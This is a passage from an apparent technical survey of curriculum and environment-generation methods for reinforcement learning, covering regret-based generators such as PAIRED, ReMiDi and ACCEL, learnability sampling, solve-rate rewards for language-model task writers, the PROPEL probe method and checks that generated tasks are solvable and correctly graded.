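The evidence on this remedy is mixed. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, it did worse than a fixed antagonist, possibly because the generator could no longer coordinate with a single antagonist throughout training. *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite for agents trained to fill in web forms. With a fixed antagonist, training stalled on hard tasks such as booking a flight, while agents trained with the population version kept learning.

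### Training the generator

A well-chosen reward helps little if the generator can't learn from it. A maze generator fills in up to 169 squares before it receives a single reward, so it can't tell from that reward which blocks mattered. Both policies also keep changing, so the same maze may earn a different reward later in training.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied two failures that follow from this. The first was a loss of variety. In mazes, the generator settled early on a narrow range of layouts, which in one version of the task became emptier during training. The researchers added an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices, to the training of the generator and both policies.

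The second failure appeared in a car-racing simulator, where the generator places 12 points that define a track. Early on, it found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist couldn't. The tracks became much simpler after about two million steps, but after five million the protagonist still couldn't drive plain round ones, which the antagonist handled easily. Mediratta and colleagues call the result a cycle of "degenerate levels", using "degenerate" to cover more than defective tasks. The simple tracks were solvable, tested a basic driving skill, and had high regret. But the protagonist wasn't learning from them, and the generator kept earning reward as long as that continued.

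The antagonist could already drive these tracks, so the researchers trained the protagonist to copy it by penalizing differences between the two policies' action probabilities. They also tried having each policy copy the other. The table shows the results for agents trained on mazes with a budget of 25 blocks and tested on 12 other mazes.

| Method | Mean solve rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 |
| PAIRED with one-way copying | 0.18 |
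| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 0.45 |
| PAIRED with both | 0.59 |
| Replay of high-regret random mazes | 0.64 |

With five runs per method, the last two methods are too close to tell apart. Copying alone didn't help in mazes, where the two policies were already about equally good. In car racing, two-way copying with the entropy bonus outperformed the replay method, and the generated tracks came to resemble real circuits.

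The original algorithm, plain PAIRED, looked weaker in the rerun. It solved Labyrinth in 27% of trials and failed the test called Maze every time. This suggests that the method was sensitive to its settings, but it isn't a failed replication, because the training conditions differed from those of 2020.

### Tasks built from parts

The argument that regret leads to easy tasks first depends on a reward for speed. Gur and colleagues point out what happens without one. Suppose that an agent scores 1 for completing a web form and −1 otherwise, and that the generator can produce only forms that someone could complete. The best achievable score is then always 1, so

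$$\text{Regret} = 1 - U^{\theta}(\pi),$$

and maximising regret is the same as minimising the policy's score. The generator is back to earning reward for failure, though at least the tasks are possible.

The easiest way to cause failure is to make the form longer. If an untrained agent has a 50% chance of filling in each field correctly, it completes a three-field form one time in eight and a ten-field form about one time in 1,000. True regret keeps rising as the generator adds fields, so it gives the generator no reason to start with short forms. An estimate based on two agents instead soon falls to zero, because both agents fail every time.

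CoDE combines the population estimate with a second term, a difficulty budget. For a task with $N$ parts out of a maximum $N_{\max}$, this term adds $N/N_{\max}$ to the generator's reward when the best agent scores above a set threshold and subtracts the same amount when the best agent scores below a lower one. With a maximum of 50 parts, for example, a ten-part form adds 0.2 if some agent can complete it and subtracts 0.2 if none can. This gives the generator an incentive to simplify tasks when the agents are struggling.

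The researchers trained agents on web pages built from 40 kinds of component, such as text boxes, menus and advertisements, and tested them on sites not used in training. Both systems used two agents to make the comparison fair.

| Test site | PAIRED | CoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 20% | 92% |
| Address | 8% | 98% |
| Payment | 16% | 93% |
| Flight booking | 20% | 95% |
| Shopping | 6% | 95% |

These forms gave partial credit for each correct field and a small penalty for each step, so they didn't exactly match the all-or-nothing case. The researchers attribute PAIRED's poor results here mainly to its agents scoring so similarly that the regret estimate became tiny. In a navigation game with keys, doors and boxes, where reward was much rarer, CoDE solved 45% of tasks and PAIRED solved 16%.

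CoDE did less well on real websites. The researchers collected 3,500 components from 200 sites, trained on combinations of them and tested on held-out sites. Login success ranged from 63% to 44% across difficulty levels, and payment success fell from 23% on the easiest level to 9% on the hardest.

The budget relies on the number of parts being a fair measure of difficulty, which the researchers acknowledge won't always be true. A generator can earn part of its difficulty reward by adding components that have nothing to do with the task, such as advertisements. The budget gives CoDE a usable signal, but because the penalty applies whenever every agent fails, it treats E the same as C and loses the distinction that regret was meant to provide.

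### Regret that practice cannot remove

Among the five mazes, D starts in the middle of the ranking with a regret of 0.5. As the policy improves, the regret of B and E falls, and once both are below 0.5, D ranks first from then on. A generator that maximises regret will then build only two-door mazes, from which the policy has nothing to learn. The more identical doors a maze has, the sooner it reaches the top of the ranking.

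Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. In their version, failing the T-shaped maze gives a reward of −1, so a guessing policy averages 0 and has a regret of 1. Ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so their regret cannot exceed 0.9. A generator with perfect information will therefore choose the T-mazes every time, however badly the policy does on ordinary mazes.

The minimax regret objective allows this. If no policy can get its worst-case regret below 1, every policy with a worst-case regret of 1 counts as optimal, including one that fails all the ordinary mazes.

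The proposed remedy, called ReMiDi, works in rounds.

1. Train the policy and the generator on regret as usual, until the generator settles on a set of tasks.
2. Freeze what the policy does in any sequence of observations and actions that could occur on those tasks.
3. Bar the generator from those tasks and train again. The policy may change its behaviour only where it can tell that it is in some other kind of task.
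4. Repeat with whatever tasks remain.

If each round reaches equilibrium, the policy's regret on earlier tasks stays the same, and its worst regret on the rest can't rise, because the policy can always keep its old behaviour. In practice, each round ran for a fixed number of steps, and training stopped after a few rounds.

One test was a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. Pulling the correct lever earns 1 and pulling a wrong one loses 1. The generator decides whether to show the agent the correct lever, and if it hides the lever, all rewards are ten times larger. An agent that guesses blindly then averages about −9.7, while one that knows the correct lever gets 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the lever is shown, regret can't exceed 2. The ordinary regret method trained almost entirely on games with the lever hidden and never learned to pull the lever it was shown. ReMiDi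 had the same success rate when the lever was hidden, about one in 64, and pulled the correct lever every time when it was shown.

The researchers also trained four simulated robots. In some tasks the robot had to walk despite disturbances, and in others it had to guess an arbitrary action. The table gives average scores for walking without disturbances.

| Training method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
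|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| Ordinary regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Irreducible regret doesn't always ruin training. In another experiment, the generator could blindfold the agent in a maze, and under the ordinary regret method it almost always did. Agents trained this way still solved many normal test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's did.

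Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments were unusually likely to draw the generator toward tasks with irreducible regret. In many earlier benchmarks, irreducible regret had caused little trouble, partly because one policy could do well on every task and partly because the regret estimates were crude. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires a way to determine whether a given sequence of observations could have come from an earlier task. A program can calculate this exactly in a small grid, but a codebase or the web would require a learned approximation.

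### Rare tasks that expose the wrong goal

Regret may be most useful for tasks that are fair but so rare that average performance hardly depends on them. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner might learn to go to the cheese or to go to the corner, and training will seldom distinguish between the two. Developers find out which it learned when the cheese is somewhere else.

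*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* starts with a theoretical comparison. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 1,000, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 from its average score. Training that is only good enough to get within 0.01 of the best average can produce this mouse, which will fail whenever the cheese is not in the corner. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not estimate its likelihood.

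Minimax regret rules out the corner-runner. When the policy can see the whole maze, some policy has zero regret on every maze in $\Theta$. Any policy within 0.01 of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 on every maze in $\Theta$, and on any mixture of those mazes it might meet after training. The corner-runner has a regret close to 1 when the cheese is nearby but not in the corner, so it isn't within 0.01 of the optimum.

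The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the generator's tasks fall short of the worst ones. It can also weaken when information is hidden from the policy, because some regret is then irreducible, and the policy has no incentive to improve on other tasks once their regret is below that level. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes, but a developer who had never considered cheese outside the corner might have written a reward that is wrong there too.

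The experiments used three grid environments.

| Environment | Intended goal | Goal the policy may learn instead | Common mazes | Rare, revealing mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

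The researchers varied the share of revealing mazes from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared random sampling with two regret methods, one that stores and replays high-regret mazes and one that also edits them slightly. Each regret method came in two versions. One calculated the best achievable score exactly by solving the maze with a graph algorithm, and the other estimated it as the highest score so far on that maze.

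With random sampling, policies learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were revealing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. In further tests, the failing policies were still competent, since they did well on common mazes and went efficiently to the corner or the dish on revealing ones.

The regret methods usually needed far fewer revealing mazes. All of them learned the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner when 1% of the mazes were revealing. The editing method with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to one maze in 100,000, because it found the few revealing mazes and copied them with small changes, so that they made up a much larger part of training.

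Training longer with random sampling was a poor substitute for using regret methods. In Cheese on a Dish with a share of 0.1%, random sampling gradually overcame the problem when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret methods did after 200 million.

The advantage over random sampling depends partly on how easy the researchers made the wrong goal to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the policy's input gave the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn as a goal. When the input gave each position once, policies trained with random sampling were also fairly robust.

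They also tested the minimax alternative by having the same methods store the lowest-scoring mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, mazes with unreachable cheese filled about 80% of the store for most training mixtures, although they made up only about 18% of the common mazes and 7% of the revealing ones. The resulting policies were incompetent even on the common mazes. Rewarding failure therefore did worse than random sampling here, even though the methods could also have found revealing mazes, which produced low scores too.

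The regret methods also failed in some cases. When training contained no revealing mazes, the replay method had none to store. The editing method also failed when its edits couldn't turn a common maze into a revealing one. Once the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, it succeeded even when the share of revealing mazes was zero. Some otherwise successful policies still failed to collect the cheese from particular squares.

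The clearest failure came in Keys and Chests, where the editing method did worse than random sampling when it had to estimate the best achievable score from past attempts. The revealing mazes have only three chests, so a policy rarely gets a high score there by chance. The highest score so far was therefore well below what was possible, which made the policy's regret look small on the mazes it most needed. The editing method filled its store with other mazes, and its greater freedom to make copies seems to have amplified the error. When given the exact best achievable score, the same method learned the intended goal.

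## Choosing tasks the policy can learn from now

The failure in Keys and Chests came from estimating the best achievable score from the policy's own past attempts. Many methods still score tasks from the policy's attempts, because solving every maze exactly or training a second policy, as PAIRED does, takes a lot of compute. In 2023, Mediratta and colleagues wrote that the leading methods draw tasks at random, select the promising ones and may make small changes to them. The generator in these methods doesn't learn, so they rely entirely on the score to identify promising tasks.

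### Replaying tasks

The policy's network usually has a second output, $V(s_t)$, which predicts how much reward the policy will still collect from its situation at step $t$. After each step, the program can check how far off the prediction was:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A positive $\delta_t$ means that things went better than predicted. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, scored each task by the average size of these errors over the latest attempt. For each step, the method adds up the current error and the later ones,

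$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to errors further ahead. The score is the average size of these sums over the $T$ steps of the attempt:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t |A_t|.$$

Predictions should become accurate on tasks that the policy always solves or always fails, so A, C and E should all get low scores. Predictions stay wrong for longer on tasks like B, where the policy is still improving. They also stay wrong on D, where the error never shrinks because the best prediction is 0.5 and the result is always 0 or 1. According to the paper, a task's score should fall as the policy revisits it, since otherwise a few tasks can dominate training, but D's score does not fall.

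The program keeps the tasks in a buffer with their latest scores. At the start of each episode it either draws a new task or replays an old one, and it picks old task $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}.$$

The first term favours tasks with high scores. With three tasks in the buffer and $\beta = 1$, it gives them probabilities of about 55%, 27% and 18%, from highest score to lowest. The second term favours tasks that haven't been used recently, because the policy has changed since they were scored and those scores may be wrong. Here $c$ is the current episode number and $C_i$ is the last episode that used task $i$. The setting $\rho$ divides the weight between the two terms.

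In tests on 16 video games, with 200 training levels per game, replay significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of them. The rule remains in use, including in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

The original method also trained the policy on each new random task. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, stopped doing this. Their robust version attempts new tasks only to score them and trains only on replayed ones, so it throws away a good deal of usable experience. The reason is a theorem about what happens at equilibrium. If a fraction $q$ of training uses the tasks with the highest regret and the rest is random, the policy's worst-case regret can exceed the lowest possible value by up to

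$$2(B^{+} - B^{-})(1-q),$$

where $B^{+}$ and $B^{-}$ are the highest and lowest possible scores. With scores from 0 to 1 and half of the training random, the allowance is 1, which guarantees nothing. It vanishes only when all the training is on high-regret tasks.

That guarantee requires a score that measures regret, which the average error does not. Jiang and colleagues offered two replacements. Positive value loss uses the same sums but counts only the positive ones, where things went better than predicted:

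$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \max(A_t, 0).$$

The other, Maximum Monte Carlo or MaxMC, starts from $R_{\max}$, the highest return the policy has ever had on that task, and subtracts $\overline{V}$, the average prediction during the attempt:

$$\text{MaxMC} = R_{\max} - \overline{V}.$$

### Editing promising tasks

Replay can only select from randomly generated mazes, which are seldom interesting in a large grid. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, a method that adds an editing step.

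1. Some of the time, the program draws a new maze, lets the policy attempt it without training, and stores it if its estimated regret is high enough.
2. Otherwise, the policy trains on a maze from the buffer.
3. The program then makes a few random changes to that maze, such as adding a block, removing one or moving the goal.
4. The policy attempts the edited maze without training, and the program stores this maze too if its estimated regret is high enough.

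In the maze experiments, the process started from empty rooms, so all the complexity came from accumulated edits. This depends on small changes to a maze making small changes to its regret, which isn't always the case, because a single block can seal off the goal. But the policy will never reach a sealed goal, so the maze should get a low score and stay out of the buffer. Other edits are useful because they change the solution without changing how the maze first looks. In one example, three edits of the same maze gave the agent similar opening views but required it to go in different directions.

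The researchers tested the finished policies on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any in training. ACCEL solved 53% of these and replay without edits solved 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful agents had roughly learned to follow the left-hand wall, a general rule that probably explains how they coped with the larger mazes. On a simulated two-legged walker, ACCEL reached almost 75% of the best possible score, nearly three times the result for replay. Starting from simple terrain mattered more for the walker than starting from empty rooms did for the mazes.

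Replay and editing help most when most random tasks are impossible. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) paired random grids with random instructions, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Many of the grids had no ball or no red square, which made that instruction impossible to follow. Policies trained on random pairs solved almost nothing. Replay and editing both worked, about equally well on average, but editing did better on the hardest pairs.

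One of their edits uses partial success. If the policy reaches the ball but not the red square, the program can make "go to a ball" a complete task, which must be possible because the policy has just done it. It can also turn the remaining instruction into a task that starts where the policy stopped, but this one may be impossible.

### What the regret estimates tracked

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the two usual estimates pick out the tasks that a policy can learn from. The task was to steer a simulated robot with a laser range finder across an 11-metre-square map. The researchers collected 2,500 maps on which a policy trained with replay had solve rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, then compared each map's solve rate with its score on each estimate.

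MaxMC showed no relation to how much the policy could still learn from a map and rose slightly with the solve rate. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability, but it was so noisy that it often ranked maps the robot had already mastered alongside useful ones. The buffers therefore filled with mastered maps as well as useful ones. The last row of the table is the researchers' own selection method.

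| Method | Mean solve rate of selected maps | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Replay with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Editing with positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Editing with MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Selection by $p(1-p)$ | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The researchers suspect that poor predictions are the cause. The robot sees only its surroundings, so early on the network can't distinguish an easy map from a hard one. A simplified calculation shows how much this could distort the scores. If each of the five mazes is a single decision with a result of 0 or 1, and the network predicts 0.85 for all of them, then a success is 0.15 better than predicted. Success has probability $p$, so positive value loss averages $0.15p$. This is 0.15 for A, which the policy has mastered, and only 0.04 for B. MaxMC scores both at 0.15 because the policy has solved each at least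 once.

If the network instead predicted $p$ correctly for each maze, a success would exceed the prediction by $1-p$, and positive value loss would average $p(1-p)$. MaxMC would score any maze with at least one success at $1-p$, which is the true regret for B.

### The variance of success and failure

Rutherford and colleagues therefore dropped the predictions and calculated $p(1-p)$ directly from repeated attempts. This is the variance of a result that can only be success or failure. Let $X$ be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Since $1^2 = 1$ and $0^2 = 0$, $X^2$ is always equal to $X$, so both have a mean of $p$ and

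$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mathbb{E}[X]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variance, $p(1-p)$, is zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half. It can also be read as the chance of a success to learn from, $p$, multiplied by the room for improvement, $1-p$. The variance also measures the size of the learning signal. If each attempt's advantage is its result minus the mean, successes get $1-p$ and failures get $-p$, so the mean squared advantage is $p(1-p)$. Whether an update helps on the target tasks depends on its direction, which the variance doesn't measure.

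| Maze | Solve rate $p$ | Regret | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, already mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, solved one time in four | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C, goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, two identical doors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| E, solvable but never yet solved | 0 | 1 | 0 |

D now ranks first from the start of training, and E has dropped from first place under regret to joint last. E's low rank may be reasonable in the short term, since the policy can't learn from the reward on E until it succeeds there once. But the method has no way to prioritize E, so it relies on practice on mazes like B to eventually produce a first success.

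The selection method, Sampling for Learnability, drew 5,000 random maps for the robot, let the policy attempt them, kept the 100 with the highest $p(1-p)$, trained on those for 50 updates and started again. The extra attempts added little time because the simulator runs thousands of maps in parallel and the network doesn't learn from these attempts. A full training run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ordinary replay.

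To compare the methods, the researchers measured how each policy did on its own worst maps.

1. Draw 10,000 random maps that have a solution.
2. Let the policy attempt each one 10 times.
3. Select the worst $\alpha$ per cent, for example the worst 1%.
4. Let the policy attempt those maps again, and report its solve rate on the new attempts only.

The fourth step corrects for bad luck. Suppose a policy has a solve rate of 90% on every map. By chance it will do much worse on some maps, and the worst 100 of 10,000 would appear to have a solve rate of about 58%. Fresh attempts on those 100 maps would bring their measured solve rate back to 90%.

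All the methods did about equally well on average over the robot's maps, but selection by $p(1-p)$ did better on the worst ones. It also did better on the worst cases in ordinary grid mazes, although most methods tied on a set of hand-designed mazes. The test covers only the worst maps in a random sample, and a search might find worse ones.

Ranking maps by $1-p$ worked as well as ranking them by $p(1-p)$ when all the maps had a solution. On solvable maps, $1-p$ is close to true regret, so the theory behind regret seems sound and the estimates of regret were the weak point. When impossible maps were included, ranking by $1-p$ performed poorly because it ranked them highest.

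The researchers also moved the peak of the learnability curve away from a solve rate of 0.5. A peak at 0.6 worked best, and a peak at 0.99 worked badly. Giving the same score to every map with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1 was worse than $p(1-p)$ but beat the older methods. Much of the benefit therefore came from leaving out maps that the policy always solved or always failed.

The formula applies only when each attempt either succeeds or fails, and the tests covered only environments without random events. For graded scores, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the score over several attempts at the same task.

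### Mazes with a locked door

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, returned to estimating regret. They added a key and a locked door to the usual grid mazes. In most random layouts the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route, so the agent has to fetch the key first. Agents trained by replay with either of the usual regret estimates did very badly on test mazes that required the key. Selection by $p(1-p)$ also did poorly, and the researchers suggest that this is because it depends only on how each attempt ended.

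Their new estimate, maximised negative advantage, looks for lost opportunities within an attempt:

$$\hat{G}_t^{(n)} = V_n^{\max}(s_t) - \left(\sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1}\gamma^{k-t} r_k + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})\right).$$

The part in brackets is the reward collected over the next $n$ steps plus the prediction for what follows. $V_n^{\max}(s_t)$ is the highest value this total reached from step $t$ to step $t+n$. Suppose the agent picks up the key, the predicted return rises to 0.8, and the agent then wanders until time runs out. The gap is 0.8, and if the prediction was right, a better policy could have scored at least 0.8 from there. The score for a maze averages these gaps over the attempt and over different values of $n$.

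The new estimate measures how far results fall below the network's predictions, while positive value loss measures how far they rise above them. In the simplified calculation where the network predicts 0.85 for every maze, the average shortfall is $0.85(1-p)$. This is 0 for A and 0.64 for B, which correctly ranks B above A. But it is 0.85 for both C and E, so the impossible maze, C, again ties for first. To prevent this, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any maze that the policy has never solved, which excludes E as well as C.

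The DEGen method also builds the maze while the agent explores it, filling in squares only when they come into view. The generator can then receive a separate reward for each part of the maze, instead of a single reward after it has filled in the whole grid.

On the key mazes, DEGen outperformed all the replay and editing methods, the best of which was replay with the new estimate. DEGen's lead grew when the training mazes grew from 13 squares across to 17 and 21, since useful key mazes are harder to find by chance at larger sizes. On mazes without keys, it only matched replay with the new estimate. DEGen also takes about four times as long to train, which the comparisons don't reflect because they measure training in policy updates rather than hours.

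### Solve-rate rewards for language models

Systems in which language models write their own tasks mostly reward the generator for a middling solve rate. For a measured solve rate of $\hat{p}$, Zhao and colleagues pay $1-\hat{p}$, and the bug-injection reward in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* is $1-1.8\hat{p}$. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, these rewards are 0 and −0.8. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, use

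$$1 - |2\hat{p} - 1|$$

as the difficulty part of their reward. They describe R-Zero, a similar loop for reasoning problems, as another system that steers its generator towards intermediate solve rates.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Program-writing reward | Bug-injection reward | Explorer-Zero difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
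| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

The first two rewards have the same shape, since multiplying the program-writing reward by 1.8 and subtracting 0.8 gives the bug-injection reward in every row. Both therefore peak at a true solve rate of about a quarter and are higher for B than for D, while the third reward, like $p(1-p)$, is higher for D. But a maze with four identical doors has the same solve rate as B, so no choice of peak can exclude every task that depends on luck.

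Rutherford and colleagues tested a score close to the program-writing reward that is highest for tasks the policy rarely solves. It did about as well as $p(1-p)$ for the robot but did poorly in a grid world with changing rules. These experiments used small simulated agents, so the result may not carry over to language models.

Explorer-Zero's tasks are long errands in simulated homes, laboratories and phone apps. For these, the difficulty reward has a practical problem. If a group of $G$ attempts all get the same result, the policy learns nothing from them, and with success-or-failure scoring this happens with probability

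$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

The chance that all eight attempts at a task fail is less than 1% at a solve rate of 0.5 but 66% at 0.05. Explorer-Zero reduces the problem by having the generator carry out each task itself before setting it, much as Alice did. The generator records the state of the environment after each subtask, and a failed attempt earns partial credit for the subtasks it completes. A policy that never finishes a task can still learn from it, as long as some failures get further than others.

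The generator also earns a bonus for each subtask it declares, which rewards padding, so the system rejects tasks with near-duplicate subtasks. On AppWorld, a set of phone-app errands, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained without human-written tasks completed 59.7% of the test tasks, compared with 62.7% for one trained on human-written tasks.

In this system, the recorded state serves as the answer key. A mathematics question has no such record, and one substitute is to treat the policy's most common answer as correct. The "solve rate" then measures only agreement among the attempts. If four of eight attempts give 17 and the others are scattered, the measured rate is 0.5, and Explorer-Zero's formula would give the maximum reward whether or not 17 is right. The most common answer is more likely to be right when nearly all the attempts agree, so a generator rewarded more for disagreement will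 tend to move towards questions with less reliable answer keys.

### PROPEL

Measuring a solve rate is quick in a maze simulator but slow for a software agent, where one attempt can take tens of minutes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes PROPEL, a system that tries to predict the result instead. It uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a neural network's internal activations.

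1. An untrained generator writes a large set of tasks. The policy attempts each one eight times, and a task counts as positive if one, two or three attempts succeed.
2. A frozen copy of the generator reads each task, and the probe learns to predict from the copy's activations whether the task is positive.
3. The generator trains by reinforcement learning. An invalid task, such as a program that doesn't run, gets a fixed penalty. A valid one gets the probe's score, and the policy makes no attempts at all.
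4. At the end, the policy attempts a fresh set of generated tasks to show how many really fall in the target band.

The probes were not very accurate. The probe for coding tasks with a 3-billion-parameter policy had a balanced accuracy of 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the share of generated tasks in the band rose in all three domains.

| Tasks and size of policy | Share in the band before | Share after |
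|---|---|---|
| Coding, 3 billion | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Coding, 7 billion | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics, 3 billion | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Bugs in unfamiliar codebases, 27 billion | 9.8% | 19.6% |

The mathematics figures cover only questions on which two other models, with two attempts each, gave the same answer every time. For software bugs, the researchers were limited to three attempts per task, so the band was one or two successes. The software row also comes from a single training run.

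Part of the gain in coding came from writing fewer broken tasks. For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the share of valid tasks rose from 67% to 91%. If invalid tasks count as misses, the share of valid tasks in the band rose from about 15% to 22%, which is less than the headline doubling. The bug writer improved even though its share of valid bugs in unfamiliar codebases fell from 84% to 75%.

PROPEL got 20.0% of coding tasks into the band using 22,592 policy attempts, all made before the generator's training. The direct method, in which the policy attempted every task during that training, used 53,664 attempts and got 14.0% into the band. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because the probe's predictions are mediocre. A plausible reason is that the direct method gives most tasks the same reward of zero, while the probe gives every valid task a graded score, so the generator can learn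 even from groups in which no task lands in the band.

However, the tasks became less varied. The most common topic made up 32% of the coding tasks for the smaller policy before training, while a single topic, sorting order, made up about 74% afterward. A weaker KL penalty made this sort of collapse worse, and in mathematics the weakest setting led to complete collapse.

To address this, the researchers trained two probes and gave each task the lower of the two scores. A task on a topic that one probe overrates then gets a high score only if the other probe overrates that topic too.

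| Coding tasks | Share in the band | Share on the most common topic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, untrained generator | 10.1% | 32% |
| 3 billion, one probe | 20.0% | 74% |
| 3 billion, lower of two probes | 17.3% | 69% |
| 7 billion, untrained generator | 5.3% | 29% |
| 7 billion, one probe | 12.6% | 67% |
| 7 billion, lower of two probes | 9.8% | 54% |

The remedy helped somewhat with the larger policy. With the smaller one, the drop from 74% to 69% is well within the variation between training runs. The wording of its tasks became almost as varied as before training, but most of them were still about one topic. The two probes probably made some of the same mistakes. In a small follow-up, the researchers trained a second probe on tasks that the first had wrongly scored as useful. This kept most of the gains without the collapse.

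### Inside the target band

A solve rate in the target band doesn't show that a task is sound. A policy that guesses among four identical doors will succeed one, two or three times in eight attempts about 79% of the time. A wrong answer key can also put a task in the band. Suppose the key contains a mistake that the policy makes in two of eight attempts, and its other six answers are correct. The measured solve rate is 0.25, close to the peak of the program-writing and bug-injection rewards, and training on this question would make the mistake more likely.

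A task can also fall in the band without being useful for training. The PROPEL experiments kept the policy fixed, so the doubling describes the tasks, not any improvement from training on them. The sorting tasks in the band could all be valid, correctly graded and suitably difficult, and a policy trained on thousands of them might still learn little except how to sort.

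## Checks that a task is solvable and correctly graded

A solve rate can't show that a task is sound, so most systems also use a validity gate, a test that each generated task must pass before it enters the policy's training pool. When a task fails, the generator may get a penalty, or an error message that helps it try again. A low reward alone would make the generator less likely to write similar tasks in future, but it wouldn't keep the current task away from the policy.

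### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest check is to run the task twice. If the task is to predict a program's output, this catches programs that crash or print something different the second time, and so have no single output to predict. It doesn't catch flaws that are the same on both runs, such as a maze with a walled-off goal or a wrong answer key. It can also miss randomness, because a program that prints heads or tails at random gives the same output twice in half of all checks.

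A working solution is stronger evidence. The generator supplies the steps along with the task, and the gate replays them to check whether the verifier accepts the result. If the verifier is sound, any task that passes is solvable, however hard it is. This doesn't show that the policy could have found those steps, because whoever built maze D can supply a perfect solution just by knowing which door hides the goal.

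A gate can also test the task with a stronger solver, or with one that has extra information such as a hint. If the solver sees only what the policy sees and succeeds repeatedly, the task probably doesn't depend on luck or hidden facts. Success with extra information is weaker evidence, because a solver that knows the correct door will always solve D.

Several solvers can attempt a task without seeing the answer key, and the gate can check whether their answers agree with each other and with the key. This exposes many ambiguous questions and wrong keys. The check works badly when the solvers make the same mistakes, which is likely if they are copies of one model.

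| Defect | Same result twice | Working solution | Stronger solver succeeds | Solvers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | missed | caught | caught | usually caught |
| Luck or hidden information | catches some random grading | missed | caught if the solver gets no extra information | usually caught |
| Ambiguous or wrongly graded | missed | missed if one author wrote both solution and key | usually caught | usually caught |
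| Needlessly convoluted | missed | missed | missed | mostly missed |
| Quirk of the policy | missed | missed | missed | missed unless the solvers share it |

The last two rows are mostly misses because convoluted tasks and quirk tasks usually have a valid solution and a fair scorer.

### Code-as-Task

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that accepts a task only if it comes with a working solution. The tasks are for agents that use software tools, such as a shop's order system. A language model explores the shop's database, writes tasks, and then trains on them. Each task consists of an instruction and three parts written in code. Here is a simplified example from the paper.

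| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Exchange the steel water bottle in my order for the glass one, and use my credit card. |
| Verification function | Returns true if the order now shows the glass bottle as the only replacement and the credit card as the payment method. |
| Example solution | Call the exchange tool with the steel bottle, the glass bottle and the credit card. |
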